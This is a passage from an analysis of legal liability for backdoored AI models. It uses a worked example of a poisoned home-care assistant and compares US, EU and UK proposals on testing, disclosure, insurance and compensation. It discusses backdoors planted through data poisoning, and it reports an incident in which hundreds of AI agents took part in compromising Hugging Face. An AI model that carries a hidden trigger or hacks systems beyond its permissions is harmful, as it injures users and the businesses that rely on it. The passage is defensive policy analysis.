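### Buyers and governments that refuse to buy

Losing customers may worry a developer more than paying damages. The developer in the example earns €30 million a year from its 200 deployers. If evidence of careful testing kept four of them from leaving, it would preserve €600,000 in annual revenue, twice what the developer saves in expected liability. This incentive to test is strongest when buyers ask for specific evidence, such as scan results for each version of the model. If they accept a general assurance, the developer can keep their business without testing carefully.

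Governments can exclude suppliers without proof of a defect. In 2024 the United States banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software because of the Russian government's potential influence over the company. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report raising a similar concern about Chinese AI models. They call American companies' growing use of Chinese models with downloadable weights a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommend barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years.

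An exclusion of this kind is most useful against a developer that plants a backdoor on its own initiative or on a government's orders. An American victim might find it very hard to sue such a developer or enforce a judgment against it, so the threat of damages would do little to deter it. Refusing to buy the model avoids the risk without a lawsuit.

A ban based on the developer's nationality doesn't reward testing. A Chinese developer that screened its data thoroughly would lose the same contracts as one that did no screening. An American developer could keep its contracts even if it had trained on the same poisoned web pages as a Chinese competitor. A rule that required every supplier to provide its screening records and to let an independent laboratory scan the weights would give both developers a reason to look for backdoors.

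## Proposals to move the loss

Legislators, law reformers and campaigners have proposed several ways to make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause. None was law in early December 2026. Most cover only the €350,000 that users lose in the worked example, not the businesses' much larger losses.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the Trump administration also wants to rely on liability lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, though experts warn that US law may not cover rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the policy to lead to disputes over who pays.

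### A model bill for American states

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. The bill treats a frontier model as a product, even if customers only have hosted access, and its developer as the manufacturer. Outputs count as part of the product, so a developer would struggle to argue that a dangerous dose in the model's answer is words rather than software. The developer also couldn't defend itself by saying that the model acted contrary to its design.

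The injured user could collect her €300,000 from the developer, or from the deployer if the deployer's conduct helped cause the injury. When dividing the loss between them, the court would consider who had access to information about the model's behaviour, which would weigh against the developer. The bill voids any promise by a deployer to indemnify the developer, so a clause like the one in OpenAI's 2025 agreement couldn't shift the cost back to the deployer. It also voids contract terms that limit claims under the act. A deployer that had already compensated the user would argue that the €150,000 cap therefore doesn't apply to its claim against the developer.

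The bill would probably leave business losses with whoever bears them now. It doesn't define "harm", and its findings mention the state's economic welfare, but it otherwise relies on existing product liability law. A court would probably keep the economic loss rule unless the legislature clearly removed it.

The bill gives developers a reason to test their models and keep the results. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether testing before release was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. The developer would have to keep its test results and logs for at least six years, and if it couldn't produce them, the court could draw an adverse inference. But none of the listed tests is specifically for finding backdoors, and a developer could run thorough jailbreak tests without screening its training data. If a court treated the backdoor as a manufacturing defect,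 even a developer with excellent records would have to pay.

The institute argues that developers have almost exclusive access to the training data and test results, while their contracts shift liability to deployers that can do little testing. Under the proposal, a developer stops being the manufacturer only if it proves that someone else altered the model in a way it couldn't reasonably foresee, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning doesn't count, and neither does a change that the developer should have known its release would enable. The strongest objection is that a publisher of open weights might therefore be liable for a backdoor that a stranger added later, although existing law would normally require the defect to have been there when the model left the publisher.

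No state appears to have adopted the bill, and Congress could block it. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft federal bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It is debatable whether that wording covers a product liability statute for frontier developers.

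### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by his office, Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the manufacturer. Durbin argues that lawsuits would force companies to design their products with safety in mind.

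According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary of the Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act, a court would have to dismiss the claim against a deployer if the developer is solvent and before the court, unless the deployer substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place. The deployer could then seek an indemnity from the developer, though this would be worth little if the developer is insolvent.

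The home-care company may not benefit from the dismissal rule because it designed the assistant, and the bill defines anyone who designs, codes, produces or owns an AI product as a developer. The rule fits a business, such as the care agency, that only uses someone else's finished product. The injured user could probably sue both the home-care company and the firm that trained the model.

It is unclear whether the bill covers business losses. Its headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", but only the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals may sue. In Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority (2012), the Supreme Court read "individual" in another statute to mean a human being. If courts read this bill the same way, the care agency and the deployer would depend on an attorney general to sue.

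The bill could still help the deployer in an ordinary contract claim. It makes contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability under the act or under state law for harm caused by an AI system. The deployer could argue that a €150,000 cap is unreasonable when a recall costs €2,000,000, though it would still have to show that the developer broke a promise. If the deployer succeeded and the developer also had to pay the users, the developer would owe €2,350,000 per deployer instead of €500,000. On the previous section's assumptions, the check would then be worth €1.41 million to the developer instead of €300,000, which is more than its €1 million cost.

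Claimants would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, which suits a trigger that fires late. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. That would make it easier to sue a Chinese developer, but not necessarily to collect from one. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, and developers could fairly object that this can't improve the testing of models they have already released.

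### Bills about rogue agents

Several of the newer American proposals followed a July 2026 intrusion in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part in compromising Hugging Face, according to testimony reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

Hawley responded by proposing to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

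This bill would probably move none of the loss in the worked example. A dangerous dose isn't hacking, and the assistant had permission to manage the files it deleted. If the trigger had instead made the assistant break into a pharmacy's computers, the pharmacy might have a claim. Hawley's examples, a crashed hospital emergency room and a bank that has to shut down, suggest that the bill is meant to protect businesses too.

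Recklessness is a poor standard for encouraging developers to test their models, because it usually means ignoring a known risk. A developer that found a working trigger and released the model anyway would be reckless. A developer that never scanned the model would have no test result to ignore, although a court might decide that refusing to look was reckless too.

Liu reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators at the hearing on the intrusion to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Ohm thinks existing law may apply to such incidents, but expects confusing case law without a new statute. Strict liability would cover the injured user's €300,000, but not the recall or the agency's lost profit.

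Opponents of new rules worry most about China. Senator Joni Ernst said that China wouldn't pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that controls the internet as tightly as China's would let rogue agents operate freely. The worry about China is a weaker objection to searching for backdoors than to a general slowdown, because a search doesn't make a model less useful.

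Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Trahan floated the draft on 7 October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In the worked example, the act should help the injured user sue the developer directly. The care agency's main obstacle is the economic loss rule, so a right to sue would help it little unless the act also set that rule aside. Whether the act would encourage testing depends on whether claimants must prove that the developer knew about the backdoor.

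### A shield for developers that disclose

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, would protect a developer from civil liability for a model's errors when a professional such as a doctor uses the model to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish documents describing the model, its known limits and the instructions that govern its behaviour, and update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. The protection would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

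The act wouldn't apply to the home-care assistant, because its users are patients at home. If a doctor had used the model to choose the dose, the developer would be immune and the patient would have to sue the doctor. A careful doctor couldn't have known about the backdoor, so the patient might bear the whole €300,000 loss. The act doesn't help businesses that lose money because of a backdoor.

Supporters argue that a well-informed professional should decide when to trust a tool, and that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from being open. This argument holds for known weaknesses, but a doctor can't learn from a published document about a backdoor that the developer hasn't found. Finding one also starts the 30-day period, so a developer could avoid that duty by not looking for backdoors.

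### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have complemented the revised Product Liability Directive by helping people who sued under national fault rules. A court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved a relevant breach of duty, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. For systems that weren't high-risk, the court could have presumed this only if the link was excessively difficult to prove.

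A developer that carelessly skipped data screening might have had to prove that screening would have missed the poisoned documents, instead of the claimant having to prove that screening would have caught them. This would have rewarded testing fairly directly, because a developer that screened carefully would have breached no duty and faced no presumption.

The withdrawn directive covered any loss that national law compensates, including business losses. French law has no general bar on claims for pure economic loss, so in France the care agency might have recovered its €400,000 from a careless developer. German negligence law generally doesn't protect against such losses. The deployer's contract would still have determined who paid for its recall.

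The European Parliament debated AI liability rules on 22 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialists and Greens want new liability rules, while the centre-right thinks Europe needs less regulation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay, and wants the new rules to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, although parts of it don't apply yet.

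The charger comparison is of limited use because the Directive already covers software that injures someone. New rules would make the most difference for losses the Directive doesn't cover, such as the care agency's. Only the Commission can formally propose them, and it doesn't appear to have done so.

### The Law Commission's consultation

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 typically imposes strict liability for AI only when the AI is part of a tangible product, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges whose view is reported in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. The injured user could probably rely on the act if the assistant was built into a pill dispenser, but not if she had downloaded it.

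On 8 October, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on provisional proposals that would remove this distinction. *Product liability* proposes treating software and AI systems as products however the supplier delivers them. The proposals also cover destroyed and corrupted data, so the users could claim their €50,000 as well as the €300,000. They cover property that people use for both private and professional purposes, but not lost profits or the cost of a recall. Courts could presume a defect, subject to rebuttal, in cases with exceptional evidential difficulties.

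The proposals keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products. One of these, the development-risk defence, could protect a developer from liability for a backdoor. Under the 1987 act's version, the defence depends on whether a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered the defect. If no developer scans for backdoors, each can argue that nobody would expect a developer to find one. The Law Commission could remove this incentive not to scan by basing the defence on what the best available checks would have found.

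Supporters of reform want a simpler route to compensation, and the Law Commission expects businesses to benefit from greater legal certainty. Sceptics can point to the Taskforce's conclusion that English law can already deal with harm from AI. But a user who sues in negligence recovers nothing if both companies were careful.

Two other British initiatives come closer to addressing business losses. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government promised in the October budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Neither initiative has yet produced a draft law.

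### The proposals compared

Any bill that the US Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The table shows how each proposal would apply to the worked example, assuming that an outsider poisoned the developer's data.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Business losses | Is a developer that tests better off? | Status |
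|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Mainly the developer, up to €350,000 | Probably not | Yes, because test records help its defence | No state appears to have adopted it |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer and probably the deployer | Possibly, through contract claims | Yes, especially if the cap falls | Introduced in September 2025, not passed |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | No change without hacking | Probably, for victims of hacking | Doubtful | Introduced by 1 October 2026, not passed |
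| CLAIM Act | More often the developer | Only if it overrides the economic loss rule | Depends on the standard of liability | Draft |
| RISE Act | No change for home users | No | No | Introduced in June 2025, not passed |
| AI Liability Directive | A careless developer | In some countries | Yes | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Law Commission proposals | The developer and the deployer, €350,000 | No | Partly, depending on the defence | Consultation closes on 14 January 2027, final report due late 2027 |

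### A duty to test

A legislature could require developers to look for backdoors. The law could list the steps, such as screening training data, scanning the weights with published methods and keeping earlier versions for comparison. Roll Call reports that at the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use. Another bill by Hawley, with Senator Richard Blumenthal, would have the US Department of Energy test advanced AI.

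A duty to check works even if the trigger never fires, because a regulator can penalise a developer for skipping the check. In the worked example, the check costs €1 million and is worth €300,000 to the developer, so skipping it leaves the developer €700,000 better off. If inspectors caught half of the developers that skipped it, the fine would have to exceed €1.4 million to deter skipping.

Opponents can reasonably say that a fixed list of tests goes out of date and that companies will do only what is on the list. Passing the tests therefore shouldn't excuse a developer from compensating an injured user.

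The law could instead let a developer keep its liability cap only if it ran the required checks and kept the results. Assuming the developer had broken a contractual promise, its expected liability would be €2.35 million without the check and €200,000 with it. That €2.15 million reduction would justify spending €1 million on the check. But it also exceeds the check's total value to everyone, €1.65 million, so the rule could push developers into checks that cost more than they are worth. Raising the cap for developers that skip the checks, instead of removing it, would reduce this problem.

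### Protection for prompt disclosure

A developer that finds a backdoor after release may be better off keeping quiet. Suppose the backdoor has not yet fired. If the developer tells its 200 deployers, and each withdraws its product and claims up to the cap, it could owe €30 million. If it says nothing and there is a 10% chance that the backdoor ever fires, its expected liability is €10 million, unless someone later proves that it hid the problem.

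The law could protect a developer that warned its customers within, say, ten days and supplied a clean model. Similarly, pilots in the US who report an inadvertent violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the regulator, though not a private lawsuit. US evidence law also stops claimants from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective, but courts often don't extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair. Extending the protection to backdoor scans would make developers less afraid of what a scan might show.

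Supporters of limiting liability for developers who disclose a backdoor early would say that an early warning prevents more harm than a later lawsuit can repair. Opponents would say that deployers end up paying for the developer's mistake. A reasonable compromise is to limit only deployers' claims for the cost of withdrawing the product and leave injured people's claims alone. This protection also needs to come with a duty to test, so that developers look for backdoors.

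### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could ensure that a small developer can pay. Trout draws on the nuclear power industry to argue that frontier developers should carry compulsory insurance against catastrophic losses, partly because insurers would then study the risk and monitor their customers. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed compulsory cover for operators of high-risk AI, with liability limits of €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for certain economic losses and property damage. The Commission left compulsory insurance out of its 2022 proposal.

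For a developer with only €20 million in assets, the check was worth €60,000. If the law made this developer insure the users' full €70 million, a fair premium would be €350,000 without the check and €140,000 after a clean result. The check would then save the developer at least €210,000, if the insurer asked for the result and adjusted the price.

Insurers have no claims history for backdoors, so they might refuse to cover developers or charge far more than the risk justifies, which would let them decide who may release a model. A hobbyist who publishes open weights for free is unlikely to buy a policy. Exempting developers below a revenue or computing power threshold would spare hobbyists, but it would leave the victims of their models uninsured.

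### A compensation fund

A fund could pay victims when the attacker is unknown, the publisher is anonymous or every company has a valid defence. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau already compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, and motor insurers pay for it through a levy. The American vaccine injury programme pays without proof of negligence and is funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

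The injured user of the home-care assistant would benefit most from such a fund if the deployer had built on free open weights and then gone bankrupt. A fund would be less suitable for the €2,000,000 recall, because the deployer would have less reason to choose its supplier carefully if the fund paid for recalls.

Opponents of an AI fund object that careful developers would subsidise careless ones. Under the vaccine tax, for example, a manufacturer pays the same 75 cents however well it tests. The fund could charge less to developers that submit their models for independent scanning, and recover its payments from any developer that skipped the required checks.
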